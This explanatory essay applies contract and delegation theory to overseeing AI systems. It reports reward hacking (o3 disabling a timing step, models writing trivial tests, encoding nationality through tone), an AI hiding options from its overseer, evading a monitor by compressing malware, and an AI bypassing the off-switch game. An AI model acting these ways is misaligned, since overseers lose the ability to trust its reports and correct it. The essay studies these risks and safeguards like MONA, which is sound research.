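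In their example, a robot earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room, and its designer never considered that a vase might be in the way. The robot knocks the vase over because going around it would take longer. A human worker on the same terms would go around it. The contract does not mention the vase, but the worker knows that employers object to broken property and that a court or his workmates would side with the employer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers should try to build systems that can fill gaps in their instructions the same way, by drawing on the norms of the society around them.

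This proposal addresses the problem that defeats Carroll's guarantee, because a worker who understands what people object to will avoid harms that his employer never listed or measured. But norms give little guidance about new kinds of action, and a system can know a norm and still break it, as o3 did when it cheated in a way it recognised as unwanted.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, models a system whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. These attributes compete for limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which pursuing such an objective indefinitely makes people's overall welfare arbitrarily low.

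Suppose a support team has 100 hours a week. It spends 20 on answering quickly and 40 on answering accurately, and wastes the other 40. If the value of its work is √(hours on speed) + √(hours on accuracy), that value is about 10.8. The company then lets an AI system set the schedule and rewards it only for speed.

| Stage | Hours on speed | Hours on accuracy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 40 | 10.8 |
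| The system uses the wasted hours | 60 | 40 | 14.1 |
| The system takes hours from accuracy | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

A system that can only find wasted hours makes the company better off, but one that can also move hours away from accuracy leaves it worse off than when it started. The company would therefore be wrong to infer from the weaker system's good results that a stronger one would do even better with the same reward.

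This appears to contradict Carroll's finding that more unlisted actions do not weaken the guarantee, but his theorem applies only when the reward measures everything the principal values. In that case, a new action can attract the agent only by producing enough of what the principal values. If the reward leaves something out, a new action may attract the agent because it sacrifices what was left out, so greater capability makes an incomplete reward more dangerous.

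Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that two changes can help. People can revise the objective as they go, which works for the support team if someone notices that accuracy is falling. Or the objective can refer to the whole state of the world, for instance through a rule that the system must leave unchanged everything it isn't instructed to improve. In the example, such a rule would stop the system at a value of 14.1 without the company having to name accuracy. The rule could cover values the designer never thought of, if the system tracks them, but it would also rule out side effects that people would have welcomed.

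### Who receives the share?

Contract theorists have begun to discuss AI agents, mostly as a future application. In their survey, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen give the example of a brand that uses an AI agent to produce its marketing. They suggest that payment based on profit or audience engagement would align incentives better than the subscriptions or per-token fees that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge (a token is a small chunk of text). They add that researchers have only begun to address the difficulties AI agents raise, including the agents' vast and changing sets of possible actions.

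In this example, the brand pays the company that provides the system, not the system itself. Carroll's model fits the provider fairly well, since the provider has real costs, wants money and may have options the brand does not know about. It could save money by quietly substituting a cheaper AI model. Payment per token does nothing to discourage this, but a share of the profit would if the cheaper model produced worse marketing. If the brand pays for engagement, the provider gains from content that makes people angry, and even a share of the profit leaves out most harm to people who are not customers.

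A provider with the right incentives must still pass them on to its model, which isn't paid. The closest equivalent to pay is the reward in training, a number that developers use to make some kinds of behaviour more likely. A trained system may not try to obtain reward the way a salesman tries to earn money. But if it behaves as if it does, "sharing output" could mean making the reward proportional to the value of what the system produces.

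This would remove some of the problems that bonuses cause. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for making a program any faster. It can collect the full reward by saving a millisecond, much as the salesman did by selling to his brother. A reward proportional to the time saved would remove this shortcut. But it would not have stopped o3 from disabling a step in the timing of its graphics program, because o3 changed the measurement and not the speed. Most of the reward hacking that METR found is of this kind. The score no longer tracked what METR wanted, so Carroll's first assumption failed, and no reward based on that score would have fixed the problem.

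Reward also differs from pay in that the developer gives up none of the output to provide it. The factor 1 − a therefore disappears from the bound, and she can count on E − c/a, where a is the reward per unit. With E = 100 and c = 4, this is 80 at a reward of 0.2 per unit, 96 at 1 and 99.6 at 10. There is no longer a best share, because a stronger reward always improves the bound. The term c now stands for whatever holds the system back from the known action, such as a penalty for long answers or a habit from earlier training. Nobody can reliably measure c, so the bound shows which way to adjust the reward but does not give overseers a figure they can rely on.

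A stronger reward is better only if it covers everything the overseer cares about. Suppose earlier training has made a system reluctant to frighten people, and this reluctance weighs as much as 10 units of reward. Frightening claimants into withdrawing would raise the system's measured output by 20. At a reward of 0.2 per unit of output, it would gain only 4 and would refrain. At a reward of 1 per unit, it would gain 20 and would go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to a similar result in economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong incentives for the tasks an employer can measure draw effort away from those she cannot. If she cares enough about the unmeasured tasks, she may do best to pay a flat wage. An overseer who suspects that her measure omits something important therefore has reason to keep the reward weak and rely more on limiting what the system can do.

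## Is it safer to list what an AI may do or what it may not do?

An overseer who wants to limit an AI system can write a forbidden list, which allows every action not on it, or a permitted list, which allows only the actions on it. If she knows everything the system can do, she can use whichever list is more convenient. For example, when the only possible actions are A, B and C, permitting A and B has the same effect as forbidding C.

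Now suppose the system can also take an action X that the overseer has never conceived of. Permitting only A and B still rules out X, but forbidding only C allows it. In the claims example, X was frightening claimants into withdrawing. If the overseer delegates the backlog and forbids only the shortcut she knows about, approving every claim, the AI takes X and she gets −10. If she permits only honest assessment, she gets 6, even though she is still unaware of X.

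A list of permitted actions also rules out unforeseen actions that she would have welcomed. Suppose X were a better way of checking claims, worth 12 to her, and the AI preferred it. She would get 12 with a list of forbidden actions but only 6 with a list of permitted ones. Both kinds of list also need enforcing, as shown by the tests in which agents reached real organisations' systems.

A list of permitted actions gives the AI a reason to tell its overseer about new ones, because it cannot use them until she adds them. A list of forbidden actions gives it no such reason, since telling her about an action can only lead her to forbid it. Even with a list of permitted actions, though, the AI can be selective about what it tells her.

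### Hiding the moderate option

*Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) studies a principal who can permit only the actions she can name and an agent who knows of more actions than she does. Auster and Pavoni have in mind agents such as purchasing managers and financial advisers, but the model also fits an AI that investigates insurance claims.

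Suppose the AI's methods vary in how intrusive they are. Phoning the claimant rates 0.4, checking the time and place recorded in the claimant's photo files rates 0.6, and following the claimant in the street rates 0.75. More suspicious claims justify more intrusive methods, but the AI always prefers a somewhat more intrusive method than the overseer would choose. The model has three steps:

1. The AI tells the overseer about some methods, which she adds to those she already knows.
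2. She decides which of these methods to permit.
3. The AI learns how suspicious the claim is and uses whichever permitted method it prefers.

Only the AI learns how suspicious each claim is, so the overseer wants to leave it some choice. But each method she permits gives it more room to overreach.

If she knows all three methods, she permits the phone call and the photo check but not the surveillance. The AI prefers to use surveillance on the most suspicious claims, so it doesn't mention the photo check. She must then either permit only phone calls, which are too weak for those claims, or permit surveillance as well. She would have drawn the limit at 0.6. The phone call is 0.2 away from that limit and surveillance is 0.15 away, so she permits surveillance, which is closer.

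Hiding the photo check also stops the AI from using it. Auster and Pavoni show why the AI still gains by hiding at least a few methods around the limit. Suppose each party's loss is the square of the distance between its favourite method and the one used. Moving the AI 0.01 away from its favourite gives it a loss of only 0.0001. But on a claim where the limit holds it 0.2 below its favourite, raising the limit by 0.01 cuts its loss from 0.04 to 0.0361, a gain 39 times as large.

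They also prove that when a simple cap would be the best rule for a fully aware principal, the agent reveals everything if and only if the actual principal already knows the action at the cap. An overseer with little time should therefore look for methods close to the limit she would set. In this example, knowing about the photo check would protect her completely, but knowing about a dozen gentler methods would not help.

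Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In a companion study, Auster and Pavoni surveyed reports from about 1,400 Italian retail investors. The less knowledgeable investors reported being offered fewer products, and they saw those products as more extreme. But someone who knows little about finance may find an ordinary product extreme.

### What the hidden methods cost

To calculate the loss, let θ be the method the AI prefers for a claim, and suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The overseer prefers θ − 0.2. The scale has no natural zero, so a negative number means a gentler method.

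If she chooses one method for every claim, her best choice is 0.3, the average of her ideals. Her expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she leaves the AI unrestricted, it always uses θ, and her loss is 0.2² = 0.04.

If she is fully aware, she caps the AI's methods at some level c. The best cap equals her average ideal over the claims on which it binds, those with θ between c and 1:

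c = (c + 1)/2 − 0.2, so c = 0.6.

Below the cap, the AI uses θ and she loses 0.04. Above it, the AI uses 0.6, while she wants θ − 0.2, so she loses (0.8 − θ)². Her expected loss is

0.6 × 0.04 + ∫₀.₆¹ (0.8 − θ)² dθ = 0.024 + 0.005 = 0.029.

Now suppose she knows of no methods near 0.6. In this case, her best rule is to permit every method she knows up to the one closest to 0.6. If the AI hides everything between 0.6 − d and 0.6 + d, those two methods are equally close, and Auster and Pavoni assume that she resolves the tie in the AI's favour. (The AI could break the tie by revealing a method very slightly below 0.6 + d.)

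A larger d gives the AI a more intrusive method for the most suspicious claims but takes away more of the moderate ones. At the best d, the total amount by which it falls short of its favourites on claims between 0.6 − d and 0.6 equals the net shortfall that remains on claims above 0.6:

d²/2 = 0.08 − 0.4d, so d ≈ 0.166.

The AI therefore hides everything from about 0.434 to 0.766, and she permits 0.766. It uses its favourite method when θ is at most 0.434, uses 0.434 when θ is between 0.434 and 0.6, and uses 0.766 for anything higher. Her expected loss is

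0.434 × 0.04 + ∫₀.₄₃₄⁰·⁶ (0.634 − θ)² dθ + ∫₀.₆¹ (0.966 − θ)² dθ ≈ 0.017 + 0.003 + 0.016 = 0.036.

| Rule | Overseer's expected loss | AI's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| She fixes the method at 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.123 |
| The AI is unrestricted | 0.040 | 0 |
| Permitted list, with methods hidden | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Permitted list, fully aware | 0.029 | 0.021 |

By hiding the methods, the AI removes about two-thirds of what she gains by restricting it. The more the two parties disagree, the more the AI hides, because d is always about 0.83 times the difference between their ideals.

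She could protect herself by becoming suspicious when the AI presents extreme options without moderate alternatives. If she refuses 0.766 and caps the AI at 0.434, her expected loss is still 0.036, so she is no worse off. But the AI's loss rises to 0.060, compared with 0.021 if it had revealed everything. If the AI expects her to refuse, it does better by telling her about the moderate methods. Such suspicion goes beyond Auster and Pavoni's model, in which she never wonders what is missing from the range.

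The example also understates how dangerous forbidden lists can be. Even with an unrestricted AI, her loss is only 0.040, because the AI's preferred method is never more than 0.2 away from her ideal. A forbidden list can even do better than a permitted one. If she already knew every method outside the hidden range and forbade those above 0.766, the AI could also use the moderate methods, and her loss would be about 0.033. The case for a permitted list is much stronger when an unforeseen action could be a disaster, as in the original claims example.

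A rule can also describe methods without naming them. Auster and Pavoni compare their principal with one who can describe every possible action but doesn't know which are available. That principal would permit an unbroken range of actions whatever the agent revealed, though the agent might still influence where the range ended. The claims overseer could likewise permit any method that uses only information the claimant has sent in. This would cover the photo check even if she had never heard of it, but it would also let the AI search submitted medical records for claimants too ill to contest a refusal. Auster and Pavoni point out that whether an indirect description helps depends on details the principal is unaware of.

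### Letting the AI propose new methods later

The overseer could instead let the AI ask for permission while it works. Auster and Pavoni add a renegotiation clause, under which the agent may propose a new action after learning the circumstances, and the principal may accept or refuse. An AI agent that must ask before doing anything outside its permitted list works under such a clause.

Suppose the overseer has permitted every method up to 0.434, as well as 0.766. A claim comes in for which θ is 0.5, and the AI proposes a new method rated 0.5. The AI would prefer this method to those already permitted only if θ were between about 0.467 and 0.633, so she infers that θ is in that range. Across the range, her average loss would be 0.025 if she accepted the method and 0.034 if she refused it, so she accepts.

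A fully aware overseer would have learned more from the same proposal. She would know that the AI could have proposed 0.49 for a slightly less suspicious claim and 0.51 for a slightly more suspicious one, so she would infer from a proposal of 0.5 that θ was exactly 0.5. Her ideal would then be 0.3, and she should refuse the proposal because the AI would fall back on 0.434, which is closer to that ideal. The unaware overseer infers too little because she cannot compare the proposal with others that the AI might have made.

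She should refuse new methods in the lower half of the hidden range but accept those in the upper half, where the AI would otherwise use 0.766. She accepts both, which is a mistake in the lower half, but the arrangement still reduces her expected loss from 0.036 to 0.033.

The trouble is that the clause also changes what the AI reveals at the start. Because it can bring up moderate methods later, one at a time, it no longer loses anything by hiding them, so it hides as many as it can. How many it can hide depends on what she already knows:

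| Distance from 0.6 to the nearest method she already knows | Expected loss without the clause | Expected loss with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 0.036 | 0.040 |

The clause helps her only if she already knows a method within about 0.24 of the cap. In the last row, the AI gets everything it wants, as if she had not restricted it. Requiring the AI to ask for permission therefore protects her least when she knows least, even though she approves every new method herself.

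### Lacking probabilities but not concepts

An overseer can know every method and still have no idea how often suspicious claims will arise. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal in this position, who chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. It shows that when the principal's and agent's ideals differ by no more than 0.5, no fixed list of permitted actions has a smaller worst-case loss than leaving the agent unrestricted. For instance, if the difference is 0.2, the principal loses 0.04 on every claim without a cap. With a cap at 0.6, she still loses 0.04 on the most suspicious claim, where she wants 0.8.

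The principal can do better by choosing the permitted list at random. In an example by He and colleagues, her ideal action is θ and the agent's is θ + 0.5, so any fixed list has a worst-case loss of at least 0.25. If she instead permits only 0.25 with probability 1/3 and everything from 0.5 to 1 with probability 2/3, the worst-case expected loss falls to 0.1875, because the narrow list does well when θ is low and the wide one when θ is high.

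The best random rule reduces it further, to about 0.166. This rule always permits a default action of about 0.408 and always excludes everything between that and about 0.592. Sometimes it also permits a range of higher actions, with randomly chosen limits. The gap keeps the agent at the default when θ is 0, because the agent's preferred action is then 0.5, halfway between 0.408 and 0.592, and it gains nothing by moving to the higher action. The principal creates this gap, which holds the agent to a lower action, whereas the claims AI gets a higher action from the gap it creates by hiding methods.

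When the ideals differ by only 0.2, randomising lowers the worst-case loss only from 0.04 to 0.0393. The overseer's loss is much larger when she is unaware of the moderate methods. Suppose the AI hides everything between 0.434 and 0.766. If θ is just above 0.6, she wants about 0.4 but gets 0.766, a loss of about 0.134. If she refuses 0.766, she loses the same amount when the most suspicious claim comes in, because she then wants 0.8 and gets 0.434. Tossing a coin to decide whether to allow 0.766 would halve her worst-case loss to about 0.067, still well above 0.04. Randomising can hedge against her uncertainty about which claims will come in, but she can only randomise over methods she knows about.

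### Permitted actions that add up to unlisted plans

In these models, the agent takes one action per task, but an AI system may take dozens. With ten permitted actions and twenty steps, it has 10²⁰ possible plans, far too many for people to check. An overseer who has approved the ten actions has therefore not considered what most of their combinations would do.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes plans in which every step seems safe but the whole is not. Reading an internal document is harmless, and so is sending an email, but an agent that reads a document containing passwords and then sends an email may leak them. *SafetyDrift*, which studies agents that typically take 2 to 25 steps, argues that a monitor that judges each step separately cannot detect this kind of risk.

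The permitted list in the claims example worked because its only entry was "honest assessment", which describes a whole way of doing the job. A computer cannot enforce an entry like that directly. It can enforce entries such as "read the claim" and "send the claimant a message", but an AI limited to those two actions could still frighten people into withdrawing their claims.

The overseer could check short combinations of actions. Ten actions make only 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples, and the password leak needs two steps. She could go through the pairs and rule out any email after the agent has read a document with passwords in it. But this is a list of forbidden plans, so it still allows every longer plan she hasn't thought of. An entry such as "send a message" also covers every message anyone could write. If she permits only complete plans that she has read, she closes these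 gaps but gives up the AI's ability to find plans she would have missed.

Restricting an AI's actions works best where people understand its environment well. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) mention a data centre management system that engineers can leave free to act within a safe range of settings. The researchers think safe limits are much harder to draw in the wider world, where there are usually many ways to achieve the same result.

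Alternatively, she could tell the AI what she has authorised and let it judge each action for itself. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests this judgement with sets of related tasks, some of which look risky but are allowed, while others look routine but require something forbidden. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but it was so cautious that it completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky.

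### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to train AI systems so that they learn only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose each step for the total reward it can expect from that step and all later ones. It may therefore learn a harmless-looking step because of what the step makes possible later, even if the overseer doesn't see the connection. MONA stops later rewards from influencing earlier steps. The system instead learns to choose each step for

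immediate reward + the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be.

She makes the forecast without seeing how the step turns out. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, she would make 200 judgements instead of 10²⁰.

With MONA, the overseer doesn't have to spot a harmful plan or even think of it. If a step is useful only as part of a plan she has never thought of, she has no reason to score it highly, so training does not reinforce it. MONA thus resembles a permitted list, which also leaves out whatever she has not considered. But it affects only what the system learns and does not block any action once the system is in use.

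Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks designed to reward cheating over several steps. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a small reward if the tests were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and a larger one if its code passed. Suppose correct tests earn 0.1 and passing code earns 1, and the code passes 70% of thorough tests but all trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which averages 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. When MONA trains the model to write tests, it counts only the 0.1 that both kinds earn, so it favours neither.

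The models behaved as this reasoning predicts. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, for example, it wrote tests that used only a list already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did better on thorough tests that neither model had seen.

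In the second task, the model summarised each fictional loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's income and expenses predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

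Another model penalised any reference to nationality in the summaries. Both training methods kept these penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the model with ordinary training still scored above 0.4. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's doubtfully, although the figures were identical. Its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

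The third task was a simple game in which an agent was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in for double the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the original researchers' published data. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did what they intended in 99.9%.

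### The limits of step-by-step approval

MONA can make a system less capable, because the system will not learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained this way would find it difficult or impossible to discover AlphaGo's move 37, whose value surprised the experts. But such a system is not necessarily limited to imitating people. They prove that if the approval scores accurately forecast how well an expert would do after each step, the trained system does at least as well as the expert and may do better.

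A lower measured reward is not always a loss, either. In the loan task, all reward above 0.4 came from using nationality, which the designers did not want. An overseer who compares only the scores would still choose ordinary training.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because the harm those systems could do was limited and developers could still detect and correct most cheating. They recommended better monitoring first. They also warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, because the system may learn to evade the monitor. For example, a system that makes money by sending malicious software might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. With MONA, it would have no reason to compress the code unless that looked useful to the overseer.

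The approval scores must also be independent of what actually happens. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to an untrained copy of the model and based the approval score on the copy's decision. The system being trained learned again to convey nationality through its tone, because the tone influenced that decision. A similar problem could arise if the overseer asked a prediction market to forecast each step's usefulness. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that it depended on cheating.

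In the box game, the approval scores came from a perfect forecast of how the intended strategy would do, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced the perfect forecast with forecasts learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of games. This is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer, because an agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat. Heath also trained the agents for at most about 3,000 steps, versus roughly a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Farquhar and colleagues had more success when they added random errors to the perfect forecast, but they sometimes had to let the agent plan several steps ahead.

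MONA does not protect against harm that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. For a very capable system, nobody knows how small that is. Farquhar and colleagues also note that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step cheating but does not guarantee that it won't happen. A system could take the first step of a harmful plan because that step happens to look useful, or it could have learned to cheat in another part of its training. Formal bounds on harm require further assumptions.

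The system still benefits from making its current step look more useful than it is. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the system could explain each step before the overseer scores it, but warn that these explanations may make it easier for the system to win approval for a bad step. If the overseer cannot judge a step without an explanation, she has to either take that risk or withhold approval.

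## Can overseers be made aware of an AI's options before it uses them?

Asking an AI system to explain its plans works only if the system reveals the option, the overseer understands it, and she correctly predicts its effects. In the claims example, the AI could leave the frightening messages out of its report. Or it could describe them as "adjusting our tone to reduce open claims", which she might approve without realising what it meant. Even if she understood, she might wrongly expect hardly anyone to withdraw a valid claim. If each of these steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed only about half the time.

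Researchers in different fields have studied each step, and a solution to one usually takes the others for granted.

### Paying for disclosure

An AI may gain by hiding options, as the claims investigator did when it did not mention the photo check. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Pram and Schipper (2025) look for payments that remove this motive when several people make a joint decision, such as which contractor should construct a building.

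A person can reveal a possibility without giving any information about whether it will happen. For example, a contractor might tell a buyer that builders digging near a railway station may or may not find an unexploded wartime bomb. This is true whatever happens, so it rules nothing out. But if the buyer had never thought of bombs, she can now ask every contractor how much finding one would cost her.

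Their procedure has three stages:

1. Each participant reports their own costs or values in as much detail as they can.
2. A mediator combines everything that anyone has mentioned and announces the combined list. Each participant then restates their costs or values for the whole list.
3. If nobody has anything to add, the process ends. Otherwise the mediator announces the additions and everyone restates again.

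In one of their examples, a contractor expects to pay 23 for item a and 41 for item b, a total of 64. A rival expects to pay 38 for item b and 29 for item c, a total of 67. These totals are not comparable because each contractor has overlooked an item the other included. After the mediator announces all three items, the first contractor adds 16 for item c, raising his total to 80.

The payments have to make people willing to report everything. Each participant receives

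the others' total value from the decision + an adjustment + an awareness bonus.

Because the participant receives the others' total value on top of his own, he wants the decision that is best for the group as a whole. This part is a standard method in economics, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. In its best-known version, the adjustment subtracts what the others could have obtained if the decision had ignored his wishes. He cannot change the adjustment by misstating his own costs, but he can change it by making the others aware of something, and he may lose money as a result.

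An auction for a plot of land shows how someone can gain by keeping another person unaware of an option. One bidder values the plot at 2. The other values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if she realised she could build a hotel there. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the first bidder keeps quiet about the hotel, he wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If he mentions it, she bids 3 and wins, and he gains nothing. He therefore says nothing and gets the land, even though she would value it more if she knew about the hotel.

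The awareness bonus makes up for this loss. It equals the most that disclosure could have cost the participant, here 1. He receives it only if he alone was the first to report everything on the final combined list, and the other participants split its cost equally. (Neither contractor would receive a bonus, because neither reported all three items.) If the bidder mentions the hotel, the other bidder wins, pays the usual price of 2 and pays him a bonus of 1. He gains 1 whether or not he mentions it, so he has no reason to stay silent.

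Pram and Schipper prove that with these payments, telling everything is at least as good for a participant as any alternative they can foresee, whatever the others do. The group then makes the decision with the highest total value, judged by everything that any of them was aware of, even if the organiser started out unaware of all of it. She can promise in advance to choose whatever has the highest total value, even though she cannot say what she will decide about possibilities she has never thought of. A court could check afterwards that she kept the promise.

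### Would it work on an AI system?

In the claims example, staying silent about the frightening messages raises the AI's payoff by 2 and lowers the overseer's by 16. A bonus of slightly more than 2 for disclosing the messages would therefore make the AI better off telling her, even though she would then forbid them. The overseer would also be better off, because the bonus is much smaller than her loss from the AI's silence.

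The AI would have to value the bonus, though. Pram and Schipper assume that everyone can pay and receive money and values it on the same scale as the decision. An AI system has no use for money. The nearest substitute is reward in training, which may not affect a system the way pay affects a contractor.

The mechanism's aim may not suit an overseer either, because it maximises the total value to all participants, including the AI. Honest work is worth 6 to the overseer and 3 to the AI, a total of 9. The frightening messages are worth −10 to her and 5 to the AI, but if the AI valued them at 20, their total value would be 10 and the mechanism would choose them. Pram and Schipper say they study efficient mechanisms, not ones that are best for the person in charge. They cite earlier work by Francetich and Schipper, which found that contracts designed to make agents reveal their costs may not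 give agents enough reason to reveal what they are aware of.

Another assumption, private values, is the hardest for an AI to meet. It means that a person who becomes aware of a possibility can tell what it is worth to her without anyone else's information. A contractor who hears about item c can work out what it would cost him, but an overseer who hears about the messages may not know how many people with valid claims would withdraw, while the AI may have a good estimate. The value of the option to her then depends on what the AI knows, and Pram and Schipper cite a theorem by Jehiel and Moldovanu that efficient mechanisms are almost never possible in such cases. The mechanism is designed to get possibilities revealed, on the assumption that people will then understand and judge them.

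An AI system comes closer to meeting another condition the mechanism relies on, that participants can misreport their awareness in only one direction. They can hide a possibility they know about but cannot report one they have never conceived of, so paying more for more awareness gets them to reveal everything they are aware of. The same is true of an AI system, but it can also produce plausible considerations almost without limit. Because the bonus depends on how much disclosure could have cost, not on how useful it was, the system might earn more by padding its report with irrelevant possibilities.

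The overseer may also hesitate to join. If the hotel had raised the second bidder's value to only 2.5, she would still have paid 2 for the land and 1 for the bonus, losing 0.5. If nobody dislikes any of the possible decisions, no participant loses in any outcome they can foresee at the start, but they can lose once someone else makes them aware of more. Pram and Schipper conclude that a person who suspects she is unaware of something may refuse to take part for fear of having to pay for other people's disclosures.

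In the procurement version, the buyer pays the bonus to the first seller to reveal everything, even if another seller wins the contract. An overseer could copy this by asking one AI system to do the task and another to list the ways of doing it. The second system would lose nothing by mentioning the frightening messages, since it was never going to send them, so a small bonus might be enough. This would help less if both systems were copies of one model and each cared about the other's payoff, because the theorem only covers a participant who acts alone and doesn't rule out two agreeing to keep quiet.

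### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People may still be unable to understand an option after an AI reveals it. The most direct test of this comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that only AlphaZero had and teach them to some of the best players in the world.

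The researchers could examine AlphaZero's neural network directly, so they did not need it to report anything. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along worse ones. They looked for a simple pattern, which they call a concept, that was consistently stronger along the preferred continuation.

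They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving that concept. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human grandmasters' games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2 in 100 concepts passed both tests, so the results provide little evidence about ideas that are hard to teach.

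Four grandmasters took part, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

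| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, is statistically significant, but they present the study only as a proof of concept. If teaching had no effect, ten changed scores would still split eight to two or more unevenly about 11% of the time. Every grandmaster saw AlphaZero's continuations before the final test, so there was no comparison group, and some of the gain may come from easier puzzles. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, although players at their level already do that.

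In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a pawn could advance to attack it, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakened the black king, which let White later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. An overseer who approved each of these moves separately would have seen the detour as pointless.

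Chess is a favourable case. People have recorded their knowledge of the game for centuries, so researchers can estimate which ideas are new, and a program much stronger than any human can mark the answers. The pupils had spent their lives learning from positions like these, and they knew every rule, so they could conceive of every legal move. They lacked patterns that connect moves they already knew. Someone in the 11th century shown a sketch of an air conditioner would have had much more to learn.

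AlphaZero's knowledge also overlaps with that of human players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns that the network developed during training. A new idea is probably easier to learn when it combines familiar ones, as AlphaZero's ideas did in the puzzles that Schut and colleagues describe. Nobody knows how much the knowledge of a system that runs a business or designs drugs would overlap with that of its overseers.

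Even in these conditions, the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles after being taught. An overseer's task is easier in one respect, since she only has to understand a plan that the AI shows her, not find it herself. But she also has to decide whether she wants the result. The grandmasters could assume that AlphaZero's move was good because it was trained to win at chess, which was their goal too.

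### When the AI knows something the human does not

To judge an option, an overseer needs facts as well as concepts, and the AI may have facts that she lacks. In the original off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The AI's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. If she is rational and knows everything the AI knows, it always does best to wait for her decision.

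Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that she knows as much as the AI. In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has some code for the job, which is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and both parties receive the same payoff if the code runs:

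| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the code doesn't run, they get 0.

Suppose that the AI always waits for her decision and cannot tell her which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is

(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

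Her rule works well for modern code but gets legacy code wrong every time, since she refuses it on version 1.0, where it would work, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. The AI can therefore do better by running legacy code without asking and letting her decide only about modern code:

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the human and the AI can do. An AI that completely shares a perfectly rational human's goals will therefore sometimes bypass her and take away her chance to switch it off.

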